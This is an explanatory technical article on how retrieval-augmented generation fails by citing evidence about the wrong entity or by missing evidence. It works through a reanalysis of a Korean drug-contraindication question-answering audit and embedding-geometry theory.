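# Retrieval errors in retrieval-augmented generation: evidence about the wrong item and evidence that is missed

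## How retrieval-augmented generation finds evidence, and two ways it fails

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of texts and a language model answers from what the search found. On its own, a language model has only what it learned in training. It cannot look up a hospital's files or yesterday's news, and it often invents information to fill such gaps. RAG supplies the missing text when a question is asked. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace the method to Meta AI in 2020. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, write that by November 2026 it had become the default way to give a model knowledge from outside its training.

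The quality of an answer produced this way depends on the search, which can fail in two ways. It can return a genuine text about the wrong entity (an entity is the particular thing a question is about, such as a drug, a company or a person), or it can miss a text that the answer needs. Someone who sees only the finished answer will usually have trouble noticing either error.

### One question through the pipeline

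Suppose a patient asks, "Can a pregnant woman take drug X?", and the system has official safety notices for a few thousand medicines. The question is adapted from *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (Bang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which describes a drug-safety system built on Korean regulatory data.

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the notices into passages, the units of text it can retrieve. The simplest method is to cut after a set number of words, with some overlap between neighbouring passages. This is fast, but it can cut a thought in half or separate a statement from its source. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* that splitting typically loses a document's author, date and section headings. If a notice names the drug only in its title, one passage may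 contain a pregnancy warning without identifying the drug. Splitting by database entry, usually with one clinical restriction per passage, avoids this as long as each entry includes the drug's name.

An encoder, a separate model, then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Typical lists have 768 numbers or more. Training arranges the embeddings so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. When the patient's question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the retriever (the component that scores passages against a query) compares the question with every passage. The usual score is cosine similarity. For a question embedding q and a passage embedding p it is

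cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖) = Σ qᵢpᵢ / (√Σ qᵢ² × √Σ pᵢ²)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' lengths as vectors, so the result depends only on their directions and lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which stand for pregnancy, drug safety and the name "X" (real embeddings have no such labels). The question is (2, 2, 1). A notice on drug X that discusses pregnancy at length is (3, 1, 1), and a notice on drug Y that happens to match the question's balance of topics is (2, 2, 0). The notice on X scores 9 / (3 × 3.32), or about 0.90. The notice on Y scores 8 / (3 × 2.83), or about 0.94, and ranks higher because its closer match in topic outweighs the difference in name.

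Many systems also run a keyword search. The standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight than common ones. It cannot match a paraphrase, but Tang and colleagues think it is often the safer choice for proper names and identifiers. Combining the two searches takes care because BM25 scores have no upper limit, while cosine scores do. A system can merge the two rankings by position rather than by raw score, or pool the results and remove duplicates.

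The retriever passes only the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k, to the next step. Tests commonly use k values of 3, 5 and 10. The cut-off depends only on rank, so a passage can be in the top-k without being relevant. *OMD-GraphRAG* (2026) notes that an ordinary retriever returns some results for any query, whatever their relevance. If the collection has no notice on drug X, the retriever will still return k passages for the patient's question.

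A reranker may then improve the order of the candidates. The retriever's encoder processes the question and each passage separately, so it can encode the whole collection in advance. A reranker processes the question and each passage together, so it can relate every word of one to every word of the other. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026), this joint processing catches negations and exact matches that separate embeddings lose. Joint processing is far too slow for an entire collection, so systems typically rerank only the best 50 to 1,000 candidates and pass on a handful. Reranking can move the notice on drug X from rank 30 to rank 1, but it can't recover the notice if the first search missed it.

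Finally, the system puts the remaining passages into a prompt with the patient's question and an instruction, usually to answer only from the text supplied, and the language model writes the answer. A system that runs these steps only once cannot recover from a bad first search. Newer "agentic" systems let the model check the results and search again if needed, but this helps only if something in the results shows that they are wrong.

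### Evidence about the wrong drug, and evidence that never arrives

The best-scoring passage might be a pregnancy warning for drug Y, which is in the same class as X. The model then replies that X is unsafe in pregnancy and cites the warning. The document is real and the citation leads to it, but the evidence is about another drug. This is false grounding, in which an answer is supported by a real passage about a different entity from the one in the question. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (July 2026) call it "deceptive grounding" when an answer presents evidence about one drug as evidence about another.

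Omission occurs when the retrieved passages lack evidence the answer needs. The search may have failed by ranking the notice on drug X fourth when k is three, or the collection may never have contained the notice. The language model gets three passages either way, so its input does not show which of these happened.

The two errors can occur together because only the top k passages reach the prompt. With k = 3, if the warning about Y ranks third and pushes the notice on X down to fourth, the prompt contains the wrong evidence and lacks the right evidence. The errors can also occur separately. If both notices are in the prompt, the model may still attribute Y's warning to X, even though no evidence was missed. If the three passages instead cover storage temperatures and package sizes, the needed evidence is missing and nothing in the prompt resembles it.

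Which way the patient comes to harm depends on what the borrowed or missing passage contained.

| Drug X in pregnancy | What the answer rests on | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | A warning about drug Y | "No" | False alarm |
| Unsafe | A reassurance about drug Y | "Yes" | False safety |
| Unsafe | No warning found | "Yes" | False safety |
| Unsafe | A warning about drug Y | "No" | Right verdict, wrong evidence |

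A false alarm may lead a patient to give up a medicine she needs. False safety exposes her to the danger that the collection was meant to prevent. When the search finds no warning, the system's answer depends largely on how its designers chose to treat that result. If the collection contains only warnings, finding none is some evidence that a drug is safe, but only to the extent that the search reliably finds the warnings that exist. The system can instead abstain, replying that the evidence does not settle the question. A test that scores only "yes" and "no" will count a right verdict based on wrong evidence as a success, although the reason the patient reads may be false of the drug she takes.

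These failures happen without an attacker, but planted documents can exploit the same weakness. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) showed that a short planted comment could change a system's report.

### Questions about more than one entity

The patient's question was about one drug, and one passage could answer it. A multi-entity query depends on evidence about more than one entity or about a relation between entities. There are at least four kinds of multi-entity query, and they place different demands on the search.

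One passage may be enough to answer "Do drugs A and B interact?", but it has to be about both drugs, and 1,000 drugs form 499,500 pairs. Any warning about A and a third drug shares one of the two drug names and most of the vocabulary with the warning about A and B.

A question that compares entities needs a passage about each one. Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, give the example "Which city is larger, Paris or Berlin?" They call this search parallel because the question names both cities, so the system can look for each independently. The typical risk is that the system retrieves several passages on Paris and none on Berlin.

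In a chain, the system cannot identify the second entity until it has found the first. Another of Brehme and Jatowt's examples is "What is the capital of the birthplace of Person C?" The country's name is not in the question, so the system has to find the birthplace and then search again for its capital. Brehme and Jatowt conclude that a simple single-step system cannot do this. Errors in the first search can also carry over to the second. If the first search returns a biography of a different person with the same name, the second may retrieve accurate facts about the wrong country.

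Retrieval can also miss evidence when the answer is a list, as in "Which drugs in the collection are unsafe in pregnancy?" The question contains none of the drugs' names, and nobody knows beforehand how many there are. If 40 drugs qualify, each with its own notice, and k is 10, at least 30 will be missing however good the ranking is.

Researchers more often use the term "multi-hop queries". *MultiHop-RAG* (2024), a widely used set of test questions about news articles, defines these as queries that require retrieving and reasoning over several pieces of evidence. They overlap only partly with questions about more than one item. A single passage can answer a question about two drugs, and a question about one company may need two articles from different years.

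### Measuring what the search found and what the answer used

Recall at k is the share of the needed passages that appear in the top-k:

recall at k = (needed passages in the top-k) / (all needed passages)

Full coverage is a stricter condition, which requires every needed passage to be among those retrieved. Suppose the question is "Which of drugs A, B, C and D can a pregnant woman take?" and each drug has its own notice. If the top ten passages include the notices for A, B and C but not D, recall at 10 is 3/4 and full coverage fails. A model working from those passages may answer correctly about three drugs, but it lacks the retrieved evidence for a complete answer.

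Mean recall can hide how often a system finds all the evidence a question needs. Over 100 questions that each need four notices, a system that misses one notice every time has a mean recall of 75% but full coverage on no question. A system that finds all four notices for 75 questions and none for the other 25 has the same mean recall. Banerjee and colleagues measured a related gap in October 2026, searching the MultiHop-RAG articles with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of queries but all the needed facts for only 19%. Full coverage can be too strict a measure, because it assumes that the test's makers marked every passage that would serve and that every passage they marked is necessary. If a second article contains the same fact, a system can retrieve that one instead and fail on coverage despite having the evidence it needs.

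Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer's statements follow from the retrieved text, whether or not that text concerns the right entity. *Ragas* (2023) introduced an automated version in which a language model breaks the answer into statements and checks each against the retrieved passages. The score is the fraction of statements with support, so an answer with three of its four statements supported scores 0.75.

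The faithfulness measure was designed to catch invention, and false grounding involves none. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect retrieved context, and Caruzzo and colleagues report that near-perfect faithfulness is compatible with evidence about the wrong drug. For example, if the answer to the patient includes the sentence "Animal studies found a higher rate of stillbirths", and drug Y's notice contains that finding, the sentence has support. A check that takes one statement at a time may never test whether the studies were of drug X.

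Faithfulness scores from different tools do not always measure the same thing. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, which checks whether an answer contradicts the retrieved text, while Ragas checks whether the text supports the answer. Systems with retrieval scored between 0.893 and 0.902. A version with no retrieved text scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. Under the Ragas formula, that version should score close to zero.

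Retrieved passages give a question sufficient context if they contain everything needed to derive the complete answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a question as having sufficient context if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in the retrieved text. Checking this requires neither a generated answer nor the correct one, so a working system can do it on live questions. In the paper's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, classified 93% of 115 human-labelled cases correctly.

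Under this definition, sufficient context must connect the answer to the entity in the question. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient for a question about where Bob was born, and a notice on drug Y is not sufficient for a question about drug X. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow the answer in the text to be wrong, so an outdated notice that clears drug X for use in pregnancy would count as sufficient context for the patient's question.

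## An error audit of a drug-safety question answerer

Bang and colleagues, whose drug-safety system supplied the question about drug X, published an audit of that system's answers in August 2025. They recorded whether each verdict was right and whether a retrieved passage backed it, so a reader can count missed evidence separately from wrong evidence. The audit covers only 300 questions and used a small language model from 2024, so its exact error rates probably won't carry over to other systems. The pattern of errors is more useful, and in places it differs from Bang and colleagues' description.

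### The system and its test questions

The system draws on South Korea's Drug Utilization Review, a national programme that alerts doctors and pharmacists to risky prescriptions. *Effect of providing drug utilization review information on tricyclic antidepressant prescription* (2018) reports that one institute writes the guidance, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety reviews and publishes it, and a health-insurance agency runs the alerts. A doctor who overrides an alert about pregnancy, age or a combination of two drugs must enter a reason or accept a lower fee.

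Bang and colleagues built their collection from the programme's public data on contraindications, which are uses that the guidance rules out. They took drugs contraindicated in pregnancy, drugs contraindicated for certain ages, and pairs of drugs that patients should not take together. The collection therefore contains only warnings and no statements that a drug is safe.

Each passage normally holds one restriction, with the drug's name, ingredients and manufacturer and a note explaining the danger. For each question, the system runs an embedding search (with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small) and a BM25 keyword search in parallel, and each search returns its top k passages. The system merges the two lists, removes duplicates, reranks the remaining passages and sends the best ones to GPT-4o mini, which writes the answer. Bang and colleagues do not report the value of k or name the reranker.

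Bang and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions about pregnancy, 100 about children and 100 about drug pairs, all in Korean and phrased as a patient might ask them. One was "Can Clocin and Simvatin tablets be taken together?" Half the questions in each set concerned a contraindicated drug or pair. They drew these drugs and pairs at random from the collection, then removed entries whose reasons were unclear or belonged to another category, such as warnings for elderly patients in the children's set. Licensed pharmacists supplied the safe drugs and pairs for the other half.

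The dangerous items came from the collection itself, so it contained the right entry for every one of them. A missed warning in this test therefore can't be due to a missing entry.

### Four kinds of answer

GPT-4o mini was prompted to choose one of four options and give a reason. Each option states whether the drug or pair is contraindicated and whether the retrieved text contains supporting evidence. The table below reconstructs the audit's counts. In each cell, the first number is for drugs or pairs that really are contraindicated, and the second is for safe ones.

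| Answer | Pregnancy | Children | Drug pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraindicated, with evidence | 44 / 0 | 44 / 0 | 29 / 0 |
| Not contraindicated, with evidence | 0 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 5 |
| Contraindicated, without evidence | 1 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Not contraindicated, without evidence | 5 / 46 | 6 / 44 | 21 / 45 |
| Total | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 52 |

The published table misnumbers the second row of each block as the fourth category, but the caption and discussion make the intended reading clear. The drug-pair answers also add up to 102, although the test had 100 questions. Leaving out the two unsupported warnings about safe pairs brings the total to 100 and reproduces the drug-pair accuracy of 0.79 that Bang and colleagues report. Those two answers are probably the surplus, but the paper contains no explanation.

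The verdicts are easier to trust than the evidence labels because anyone can check a verdict against the official list. The evidence label depends partly on which option GPT-4o mini picked for its own answer. Bang and colleagues also describe checking whether a retrieved passage explicitly supported each reason, but they don't say who did the checking or how often the result differed from the model's choice. They also didn't measure recall at k. An answer could still be labeled "without evidence" if the right entry reached the prompt and the model overlooked it. Their description of the missed drug pairs as "major retrieval failures" is therefore a reasonable guess about which component failed.

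### Missed warnings

The system wrongly cleared 5 of the 50 drugs contraindicated in pregnancy (10%), 6 of the 50 contraindicated for children (12%) and 21 of the 50 contraindicated drug pairs (42%). With so few questions, the 95% confidence intervals for these miss rates are wide, running from about 4% to 21% for pregnancy, 6% to 24% for children and 29% to 56% for pairs. The gap between single drugs and pairs is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between pregnancy and children could easily be chance.

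This result conflicts with the abstract, where Bang and colleagues report accuracies of 0.94 for age groups, 0.87 for pregnancy and 0.89 for drug pairs. Their results table gives 0.92, 0.94 and 0.79, which agree with the audit's counts. The discrepancy matters most for drug pairs, because an accuracy of 0.89 allows 11 errors in 100 questions, and the audit found 21 missed pairs alone.

In all 32 missed warnings, the model answered "not contraindicated, without evidence". Bang and colleagues treat this as the desired answer for a safe drug. They reason that a collection of warnings should contain nothing relevant to a safe drug, so finding nothing is grounds for clearing it. But the retriever always returns something, so "nothing found" can only mean that the model identified none of the retrieved passages as being about the drug. As with the notice on drug X, the prompt does not show whether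 the collection lacks a warning or the search missed it, and the model answers "not contraindicated" in both cases.

How much that reassurance is worth depends on the miss rate and on how common dangerous questions are:

P(contraindicated | nothing found) = m × d / (m × d + s × (1 − d))

Here d is the share of questions that concern a contraindicated item, m is the share of contraindicated items for which the system finds nothing, and s is the share of safe items for which it finds nothing. For drug pairs in the audit, m = 21/50 and s = 45/52. With d at one half, as in the test, about a third of the pairs that the system clears in this way are dangerous. If only one question in 100 concerned a dangerous pair, this share would fall to about 0.5%. The system would look far more reliable in use, but it would still overlook 42% of the dangerous pairs that patients asked about.

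None of the four options allows the model to abstain. If it abstained whenever it found nothing, it would avoid the 32 missed warnings but also lose 135 correct clearances. A collection that holds only warnings can never supply positive evidence that a drug is safe, so a system that required such evidence could never clear any drug.

Even a perfect search would miss some dangers, because the official list is incomplete. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Current Prescription Status of Contraindicated Drug Combinations Causing Serotonin Syndrome*, examined Korean insurance claims for combinations that can cause serotonin syndrome, a life-threatening drug reaction. They found 163 patients prescribed combinations that international databases list as contraindicated. The Korean review programme listed the combination for only 105 of them, so a system built on the Korean data would find no warning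 for the other 58. Bang and colleagues' test could not detect such omissions, because they took every dangerous item from the list.

### Why drug pairs may be harder to find

A likely reason for the high miss rate on pairs is that many entries look almost the same. For example, 식품의약품안전처's *의약품 병용금기 성분 등의 지정에 관한 규정 일부개정고시* (2019), a notice amending the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety's official lists, added 18 contraindicated pairs, numbered 1,010 to 1,027. The first nine all name elbasvir with grazoprevir, a combination medicine for hepatitis C, and differ only in the partner drug, such as carbamazepine, efavirenz or phenytoin. The same notice added only one entry for elbasvir with grazoprevir to the pregnancy list.

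Only one entry for this medicine thus covers pregnancy, so a pregnancy question has one entry to match. A question about taking the medicine with phenytoin also has one right entry, but eight others name the same medicine and warn of the same general kind of danger. If k is five and the retriever gives the second drug's name too little weight, all five retrieved entries can be about the wrong drug pair.

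Brand names probably make the crowding worse. According to *Evaluation of preventable adverse drug reactions* (2018), the Korean programme monitors 33,550 drug products and 2,070 ingredients, or about 16 products for each ingredient. Bang and colleagues' entries include the manufacturer, which suggests that the collection lists products separately. If two ingredients each came in 16 products, one forbidden pair of ingredients would become 256 forbidden pairs of products. An entry for a different brand with the same ingredients could still lead to the right verdict, but only if the model correctly identified the ingredients in the patient's brand.

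The collection lists each forbidden pair, so the model only has to find and read the entry. That design poorly fits Bang and colleagues' alternative explanation, that drug interactions "may require complex pharmacological reasoning". The model gave the right verdict for all 29 contraindicated pairs where it had evidence.

Korean grammar may also have contributed to the misses. In the paper's sample questions about a single drug, the drug's name stands alone as a word, but in all three sample questions about pairs, the first name has a particle meaning "and" or "with" joined to its end. A keyword search that splits text at spaces would treat the name and particle as one new word and fail to match it with the name in the collection. This is speculation, because Bang and colleagues don't describe how their keyword search splits Korean text. If this is right, some of the misses had little to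 do with crowding, and a better text splitter would fix them.

A record of the passages retrieved for each of the 21 missed pairs would help a great deal in choosing between these explanations. If the right entry was not among a pair's passages, the search was at fault, and the entries retrieved instead would show whether other pairs with the same drug had displaced it. Running each search alone, and then both without the reranker, would narrow the cause further. The paper contains no such comparison. A system that can identify both drugs could also, in principle, avoid some of the difficulty by looking the pair up by exact name instead of ranking passages by similarity.

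### Wrong evidence behind right verdicts

In the audit, the system judged 12 safe drugs or drug pairs "not contraindicated" but presented evidence of a contraindication, in 3 cases for pregnancy, 4 for children and 5 for drug pairs. Bang and colleagues mention only two cases for children in their discussion, but the children's answers add up to 100 only with four. They call such cases false grounding and warn that the system may mislead users "by incorrectly suggesting that a safe drug poses a risk".

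That would be a false alarm, but none of the 12 verdicts was a false alarm. The reported accuracies confirm this, because they match the counts only if the false-grounding cases are treated as correct. For pregnancy, the correct verdicts are 44 supported warnings, 1 unsupported warning, 46 unsupported clearances and the 3 false-grounding cases. These add up to 94, and the reported accuracy is 0.94. If the 3 cases had been warnings about safe drugs, accuracy would have been 0.91. For children, the reported accuracy is 0.92, and it would have been 0.88 without the false-grounding cases. For pairs, leaving out the two surplus answers, the figures are 0.79 and 0.74.

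All 12 cases therefore count as successes in the accuracy figures, but Bang and colleagues print none of the answers, so we can't judge whether they would have served a patient well. The model may have disregarded the retrieved warning because it was about another drug, which would be a good response to a poor search. Or it may have written "not contraindicated" and then described a danger, which would confuse the patient. The model's choice of the option "with evidence" is also hard to interpret, because a warning about drug Y can't support a verdict that drug X is safe.

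Bang and colleagues attribute the wrong retrievals to "semantic similarity to an actually contraindicated drug". This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they do not report similarity scores or identify the drugs whose warnings the system retrieved. The collection has no warning to match a question about a safe drug, so any warning of the relevant kind that the retriever returns must be about something else. This was true of all the safe items, not just these 12. The search may have behaved much the same on all of them, and the model may have labelled the passages differently for the 12.

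They also describe false grounding as more frequent for drug pairs. Five cases against four and three is well within what chance would produce.

The actual false alarms are in another row of the table. The system wrongly called five safe drugs or drug pairs contraindicated (one for pregnancy, two for children and two pairs), and it chose "without evidence" each time. The model may have invented these dangers, or it may have read a warning about a similar drug, assumed that it applied to the drug in the question, and labelled the result an inference. The second case would be full false grounding, recorded in a category that supposedly involves no evidence.

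Some of the 117 correct warnings that cited evidence could also be based on wrong evidence. To check the reasons in these answers, Bang and colleagues compared each answer's keywords for the type of harm with those in the official explanation. For pregnancy, they set aside 13 of the 44 warnings because the official reason was too vague, for instance "insufficient safety data in pregnant women". The remaining 31 answers only twice named a type of harm that was missing from the official reason, once a genetic harm and once a placental one. They found no such additions for children or for pairs.

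The check gives some reassurance that the system didn't invent its reasons, but much less that it didn't borrow them from another drug's entry, because similar drugs tend to have similar dangers. The official reason for not combining Clocin and Simvatin is a higher risk of muscle damage. If the system had retrieved an entry for Clocin and a different cholesterol drug, the reason might well have been muscle damage too, and the keywords would have matched. The check is therefore weak when the retrieved entry is about a similar drug, which is also when false grounding is most likely.

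### From too many warnings to too few

Bang and colleagues present the system mainly as an improvement on GPT-4o mini without retrieval, and on accuracy it plainly is one. The unaided model scored 0.52 for pregnancy, 0.50 for children and 0.51 for drug pairs. Since half the items in each set were contraindicated, these scores look like guessing. A second measure in the same table, the F1 score, points to something else. For the verdict "contraindicated" it is

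F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of contraindicated items that the model labels contraindicated, FP is the number of safe items that it labels contraindicated, and FN is the number of contraindicated items that it labels safe. On 100 questions split evenly between contraindicated and safe items, a coin toss would give about 25 of each and an F1 of 0.50. A model that answered "contraindicated" every time would have TP = 50, FP = 50 and FN = 0. Its accuracy would be 0.50, the same as the coin toss, but its F1 would be 100/150, or 0.67.

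The unaided GPT-4o mini had F1 scores of 0.68, 0.67 and 0.67. Only a few whole-number counts of right and wrong answers produce both those scores and the reported accuracies, and in all of them the model answered "contraindicated" at least 97 times out of 100. The table below compares the implied errors with those of the system with retrieval.

| Questions | Safe items wrongly called contraindicated, unaided (inferred) | The same, with retrieval | Contraindicated items wrongly cleared, unaided (inferred) | The same, with retrieval |
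|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 48 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Children | 50 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Drug pairs | 48 or 49 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 21 |

The counts for the unaided model are inferred, because Bang and colleagues print only its scores. The inference treats the reported F1 as the score for "contraindicated". They label it "macro-averaged", meaning an average of the scores for the two verdicts, but a macro-averaged F1 can't exceed accuracy on a balanced test, and all their unaided F1 scores do. The F1 could in principle be the score for "not contraindicated", which would mean the unaided model gave that verdict nearly every time, but the system's own results on drug pairs are evidence against this. With the two surplus answers left out, the audit's counts give an F1 of 0.73 for "contraindicated" and 0.83 for "not contraindicated", and the reported figure is 0.73. This assumes that Bang and colleagues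 used the same formula for every model.

On this reading, retrieval cut the total number of errors from about 147 to 37, but 32 of those 37 were missed dangers, whereas the unaided model's errors were almost all false alarms. The unaided model was not usefully safer, since a patient learns nothing from a warning that comes with every drug and may soon stop listening. But if a patient had asked about one of the 21 missed pairs, the model alone would almost certainly have given a warning, while the system with retrieval would have reassured them after searching an official database that contained the warning.

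The two other unaided models in the test also tended to call safe drugs contraindicated, though not always as often. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 8B called all 100 drugs in the pregnancy set contraindicated. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers varied more, but it did worse on the children's questions, where it warned about 46 or 47 of the 50 safe drugs and only 36 or 37 of the 50 contraindicated ones.

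These are all small models from 2024, and a newer one may behave differently. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, tested an unaided model on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025. They asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions and compared its replies with UpToDate, a commercial interaction checker. The model raised 726 alerts, and UpToDate listed no interaction at all for 349 of them. UpToDate listed no serious interactions for 17 patients, but the model raised at least one alert for each of them.

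The task differs from Bang and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, and a request to look for interactions may encourage warnings. Ceylan and colleagues also treat UpToDate as a point of comparison, not as the truth. Still, over-warning does not seem confined to the smallest models. Despite over-warning, the model also failed to report 25 interactions that UpToDate classed as serious enough to consider changing the treatment.

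## What theory says about similarity and coverage

Bang and colleagues attributed the wrong warnings to semantic similarity, and part of that explanation can be checked without an experiment. An embedding search ranks passages by simple arithmetic, so one can calculate when a passage about the wrong drug will outrank one about the right drug. There are also theorems about what embeddings of a given size can represent, and researchers have argued since 2025 about how much these matter in practice.

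### Why a close match can be about the wrong drug

In a toy example, an encoder builds each text's embedding from two parts, one for the topic and one for the drug's name. The topic part has length 0.9 and the name part 0.436, so the whole vector has length 1 (0.9² + 0.436² ≈ 1). The parts for unrelated topics are at right angles to each other, and so are the parts for different names. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, but the example shows what happens when topic outweighs name.

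The cosine similarity between a question and a passage is then

score = 0.81 × topic match + 0.19 × name match

where each match is 1 for the same topic or name and 0 for unrelated ones. For a question about drug X in pregnancy, the scores are:

| Passage | Score |
|---|---|
| Drug X in pregnancy | 1.00 |
| Drug Y in pregnancy | 0.81 |
| Storing drug X | 0.19 |
| Storing drug Y | 0.00 |

The right passage ranks first if it is in the collection and keeps to the topic. If the collection has no notice on X in pregnancy, the warning about Y ranks first, far ahead of anything about X. That warning can also rank first when the right notice exists. If the notice on X covers dosage and side effects as well as pregnancy, for example, its topic match might be only 0.7. Its score would then be 0.81 × 0.7 + 0.19, or about 0.76, which is below Y's 0.81.

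Setting a minimum score would not fix this, because a minimum of 0.8 would keep the warning about Y and discard the mixed notice on X. Two texts either concern the same drug or they don't, but cosine similarity combines everything they have in common into one score, which doesn't show how much the drug's name contributed.

Similar names make the wrong item harder to outrank. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B embeddings of everyday things. "Black tea" and "iced tea" were 33 degrees apart. Even "feta cheese" and "wrestling" were only 62 degrees apart, where 90 would mean no similarity. If the names of X and Y were as close as the two teas, their name match would be 0.84 and the warning about Y would score 0.97. The notice on X would then need a topic match above 0.96 to outrank it.

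The same arithmetic suggests why drug pairs could be harder to find than single drugs. A question about taking X with Y has to divide its name part between two names. If the split is equal, the entry for X with Y scores 1, while an entry for X with another drug Z matches half of the name part and scores 0.81 + 0.095, or about 0.905. The right entry's lead is then 0.095, compared with 0.19 for single drugs. Near-identical entries, like those for the hepatitis C medicine, would therefore crowd out the right one more easily, although the arithmetic can't show that this caused the misses in Bang and colleagues' audit.

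### How training can favour topics over names

Encoders usually learn by contrast. Training presents a question with its right passage and some wrong ones, called negatives, and adjusts the encoder so that the right passage scores higher. A common measure of error, InfoNCE, is

loss = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)) )

s⁺ is the right passage's score, the sᵢ are the negatives' scores, and τ is a small constant that sharpens the differences between scores. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss. Shah and colleagues explain that the easiest negatives to obtain come from the same training batch. In a batch of 100 questions and their passages, the other 99 passages count as wrong for each question.

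In a general collection, those 99 passages are about unrelated topics such as football or tax law, and the toy encoder scores them all at 0. With τ = 0.05 the loss is about 0.0000002, so training barely changes the encoder, even though names make up only 0.19 of the score. If Y's pregnancy warning replaces one of the 99, it scores 0.81 and the loss rises to about 0.02, roughly 100,000 times as much. The warning shares a topic with the correct passage, so the encoder can reduce this loss only by giving more weight to names. The final weight on names therefore depends on how often training includes such look-alikes.

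Shah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about real training in their review. Random negatives teach an encoder only to separate topics coarsely. To learn finer distinctions, it needs "hard" negatives, which resemble the right answer. The choice of hard negatives matters too. Developers often find them with BM25, the keyword search. If BM25 returns passages that share the drug's name but discuss something else, training on them would presumably teach the encoder to rely less on the name. Searching with the partly trained encoder would be more likely to find the warning about Y. But some hard negatives are good answers that nobody marked, so developers filter out those that a stronger model classifies as relevant. This filter could also remove passages about closely related drugs.

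Retrievers are likely to make the most errors on rare names. An encoder learns to distinguish a name from a similar one only if its training text contains both, and a newly approved drug may not appear there. Encoders also split unfamiliar words into fragments, which several names may share. An encoder may then represent a rare drug's name as little more than "some drug", so the part of the embedding that encodes the name is nearly the same for all rare drugs. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that small predictive models can identify them in advance. The misses are therefore at least partly systematic. Only controlled tests can measure how often trained retrievers confuse similar items.

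### Which sets of documents a search can return

Comparisons and lists raise a different problem because they need several passages at once. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (August 2025) examined which sets of documents can be the top-k results for at least one query.

The number of dimensions in an embedding can limit which sets of documents a search can return. In two dimensions, if all embeddings have length 1, every document is a point on a circle, and a search returns the k points nearest to the query. Those points are always next to each other on the circle. With four documents and k = 2, a search can return the four neighbouring pairs but never either of the two opposite pairs, whatever the query. With 46 documents, it can return only 46 of the 1,035 pairs. With more dimensions, a document can have more neighbours, so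 more sets become possible.

To generalise this, Weller and colleagues write the right answers as a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each document, where an entry is +1 if the document is relevant to the query and −1 if it isn't. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions among its rows, and the sign rank of this matrix is the smallest rank of any real matrix whose entries have the same signs. They prove that the embedding dimension needed to place every relevant document above every irrelevant one for each query is either the sign rank or one less.

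Scores computed from embeddings with d numbers form a matrix of rank at most d. If the ranking is right, each query has a threshold score that separates its relevant documents from the others. Subtracting each query's threshold from its row makes the entries positive for relevant documents and negative for the rest, and raises the rank by at most one. The sign rank is therefore at most d + 1. In the other direction, any matrix of rank d with the right signs splits into query and document vectors with d numbers each, and their scores rank the documents correctly. Mathematicians already knew that sign rank has no upper limit, so for any fixed dimension, there is some pattern of right answers that no embedding model of that dimension can reproduce.

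The obvious candidate for a hard pattern is the one where every possible set of k documents is the answer to some query. Its sign rank turns out to be low. S and colleagues pointed out in March 2026 that, by an older result, 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough when no query has more than k relevant documents. For k = 2 that is five dimensions, whether the collection holds 46 documents or a billion. Number the documents and give document j the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). For the query whose answers are documents a and b, take the polynomial

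−((j − a)² − ¼) × ((j − b)² − ¼)

and use its five coefficients as the query vector. The product of the two vectors is the polynomial's value at j, which is positive for documents a and b and negative for every other document.

These embeddings would be unusable in practice because right and wrong answers would have almost the same score. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) study the margin, which is the smallest distance between any document's score and the threshold when all vectors have length 1. For a construction of this kind with 50,000 documents, they can guarantee a margin of about 7 × 10⁻²¹, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. In the current version of their paper, Weller and colleagues acknowledge the low sign rank and base their main bound on a margin instead.

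The reasoning behind this bound is geometric. Suppose that, for every query, relevant documents score at least m and irrelevant ones at most −m. Any two queries with different answers disagree about at least one document, which scores at least m with one query and at most −m with the other. The two query vectors must therefore be at least 2m apart. Only a limited number of points can keep that distance on a sphere of d dimensions, and the search needs one point for each possible set of k documents out of n. This gives

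d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets.

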